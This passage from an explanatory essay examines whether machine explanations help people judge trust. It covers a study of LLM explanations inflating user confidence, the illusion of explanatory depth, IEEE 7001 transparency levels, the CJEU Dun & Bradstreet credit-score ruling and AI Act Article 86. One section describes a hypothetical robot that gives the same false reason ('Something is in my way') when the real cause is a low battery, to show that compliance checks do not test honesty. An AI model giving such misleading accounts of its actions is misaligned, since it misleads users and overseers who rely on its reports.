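Trust differs from the other measures because more of it isn't always better. If the robot often misjudges how much room it has, a good explanation should make the nurse trust it less.

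In several experiments, some measures improved more than others. The StarCraft II explanations improved people's predictions but did not significantly increase their trust. Hong and Roth's volunteers gained far more confidence than accuracy. Winikoff's contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, but people didn't consistently prefer them.

### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

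In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied whether explanations help people judge when to trust a language model. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now old. Participants read a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. In the two main experiments, 301 people each did this for 40 questions.

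The researchers scored these estimates in two ways. Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches the share of answers that are right. To measure it, the researchers grouped the answers by confidence and calculated

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose someone gives 30 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 18 (60%) are right. She gives ten more a 50% chance, and five are right. Her calibration error is 30/40 × 0.3 + 10/40 × 0 = 0.225, where 0 is a perfect score.

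Discrimination is how often a correct answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one, with 50% expected by chance. For comparison, the researchers also scored each model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. This confidence is the probability the model assigned to its answer being right.

| Model | Discrimination by the model's internal confidence | Discrimination by people who read its explanations |
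|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.1% | 58.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 74.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% | 59.2% |

The models therefore had information about their own reliability that their explanations didn't convey. People's calibration error was also much larger than the models' in all three cases. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right.

In the second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations' length and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were most confident in an answer after a long explanation and least confident after the bare sentence. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations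 and 57% with the bare sentence, and a statistical comparison moderately favoured no real difference.

These explanations were arguments that an answer was correct, not accounts of what had caused the model to give it, so the result is only indirect evidence about causal explanations. Still, a chatbot that answers "Why did you do that?" produces the same kind of fluent text, and a listener who can't check it has little to go on except how it reads.

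The wording had a more useful effect, making people less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model that matched its wording to its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. Both calibration and discrimination improved.

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves after seeing the model's response, but matching the response's wording to the model's confidence didn't make them right more often. Most of them didn't know the subjects well enough to find a better answer. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of the same cases. Knowing when to doubt a machine helps most when the listener has another source of help, as the nurse does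 if she can call a technician.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Satisfaction is a poor measure of understanding partly because people misjudge how well they understand things. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
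2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

In several versions of the experiment, people claimed to understand the items less well after trying to explain them than before. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Mills and Keil (2004), who looked for this illusion in schoolchildren, write in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that adults recognise it once they have to explain something.

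The illusion may arise because people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can mean either. Someone who asks it while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. A nurse who sends parcels with the delivery robot every day may feel she understands it because she knows how to load it and where it goes.

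Instead of relying on the listener's rating, an investigator can ask her to explain the robot's stop in her own words, or to predict what it will do in a new place. The test cases need care, because a wrong prediction can result from either a misunderstanding or a flawed explanation. Suppose she has heard "The walls were too close on both sides." If she predicts that the robot will stop with readings of 3 and 0, she has misunderstood, since only one side is close. If she predicts that it will drive on with readings of 3 and 1, she has applied the explanation correctly, but the explanation doesn't fit this case, because the robot stops whenever the readings add up to 4.

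The investigator should also avoid cases that anyone could get right. A nurse with nearly any theory of how a robot works would predict that it will stop when it faces a narrow gap between two cupboards, so a correct prediction reveals almost nothing about what she learned.

### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

Some standards already specify what information a machine should be able to give its users. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* introduces IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering organisation IEEE that sets five levels of transparency for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers.

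*IEEE P7001*, by Winfield, Booth and colleagues, describes the draft that led to the standard. The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of an action, and at a level of abstraction that means something to the recipient. This definition covers three of the four demands on a good answer but leaves out the fourth, that somebody can check the answer.

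For the end users of robots, the draft's levels are:

| Level | What the robot's makers have to provide |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual describing how the robot behaves in different circumstances |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation in place of a plain manual |
| 3 | A function that answers "Why did you just do that?" in speech or text |
| 4 | A function that answers "What would you do if …?" |
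| 5 | Not defined |

A designer can provide one level without providing the levels below it. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues thought levels 3 and 4 were beyond what robots could do at the time, although methods were emerging.

Non-experts can check level 4 answers more easily than level 3 answers. A nurse can ask the delivery robot what it would do if she parked a trolley on its left, then park one there and watch. A level 3 answer is about something that has already happened, so to check it she would have to recreate the situation or find a record of it.

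Robert Wortham and Andreas Theodorou, who co-wrote the draft paper, had earlier worked with Joanna Bryson on experiments in which untrained people watched a small robot. In results published in 2017, those who also saw a live display of the robot's decision-making understood better what it was doing. The experiments tested what the observers had understood, but the draft's levels for users don't require such a test. An assessor only has to check whether the robot has the feature for a given level.

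That creates a loophole, because a robot that says "Something is in my way" at every stop has a working "why" function. The word "honest" in the definition should rule this robot out when the real cause is a low battery, and Winfield and colleagues write that false or deceptive information can't comply. But the level 3 test doesn't compare the robot's answers with the causes of its actions.

The logs described in the levels for accident investigators would supply the evidence for such a comparison. At level 2, a robot keeps a time-stamped log of its sensor readings, the commands it received and its movements. At level 4, it also logs the reasons for its high-level decisions. However, the levels for different groups are independent, so a robot could answer every "why" question and keep no log. Even a logged reason needs testing if the same software writes both the log and the answer.

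The draft also leaves the choice of level to a risk assessment, and a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. Winfield and colleagues give the invented example of a hospital cleaning robot. It needs a manual and an online visual guide, but no "why" or "what if" function, because it has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. The makers of the delivery robot could make the same argument. The nurse might learn from a light that the robot has stopped deliberately, but she would still have to find out whether to move it or charge it.

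### The phone contract that a credit score blocked

The law requires more when a machine's decision seriously affects someone. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, had used an automated assessment to judge that she wasn't creditworthy.

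CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached her score. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. In 2019, an Austrian court ruled that this wasn't enough for her to understand her score.

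The information also appeared to be false. The score the firm gave CK indicated very good credit, but the assessment it had supplied to the phone company led the company to refuse her. The Vienna court that had to enforce the 2019 decision therefore asked the Court of Justice what the firm must disclose and whether CK must be able to verify it. The Vienna court warned that if she could not, any company could supply incorrect information and make the right useless.

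An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed giving CK the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted the same. To let her check this, the firm would also provide a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining it.

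The Court derived this standard from the purpose of the explanation. The GDPR gives people the right to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. An engineer could use the formula to calculate a score, but most customers couldn't use it to find out which fact about them led to the refusal.

The Court added that a national court could find it sufficient to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. This applies the but-for test to the input. For example, a company might tell an applicant that she would have been accepted if she had lived at her address for two more years. If the company has the wrong date for her move, she can then point out the error. Such a statement can be useful even when it concerns something she can't change, such as her date of birth,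 because she learns that her age counted against her.

The Court offered this as one possibility, not a requirement, and an explainer who uses it has to choose the variations carefully. Suppose a scoring system starts everyone at 100 points, takes off 30 for a recent move and 30 for being under 25, and accepts anyone with at least 80. An applicant with both deductions has 40 points. Removing one deduction would give her 70, and she would still be refused. A company that varied one fact at a time could truthfully say that neither her recent move nor her age changed the result. She would learn the cause only if the company varied both together, just as it took two changes to get the robot moving when its battery was low and the walls were close.

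The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that the Court leaves the dispute for the court in Vienna to decide.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right in CK's case applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides this right.

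The delivery robot's stop would almost certainly fall outside it, because stopping in a corridor is not a decision of this kind about the nurse.

Under the original Act, the requirements for high-risk systems and the right to an explanation in Article 86 were both due to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the new dates don't by themselves postpone the right to an explanation.

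If the right applies before the other requirements do, a bank may have to explain a scoring system's role before the Act requires the developer to give the bank instructions for interpreting the system's output.

### Whether anyone has to prove that an explanation is true

The Court's phrase "actually applied" comes closest to a legal requirement of faithfulness, because a convincing account of some other procedure wouldn't satisfy it. The Court also held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why its actual assessment differed from the result it gave CK, if the Vienna court confirms the difference. But the ruling doesn't require a company to test its explanation, and it doesn't give CK the means of verification that the Vienna court had asked about. Article 86 requires explanations to be clear and meaningful, but it also sets no test of whether they are true.

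If a company says that its explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court describes this as balancing competing rights, but the same access would also let the regulator or court check the explanation. The GDPR also lets regulators demand whatever information they need for their work.

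For a credit score, a regulator could run a simple check by entering each change that the company says would have altered the result into the version of the system that made the decision, and seeing whether the result changes. It should also try some changes that the explanation implies would make no difference, in case the company has left out an important factor. The expert's list of other people's scores would help reveal such an omission, and a regulator could examine the list without showing CK anyone else's data.
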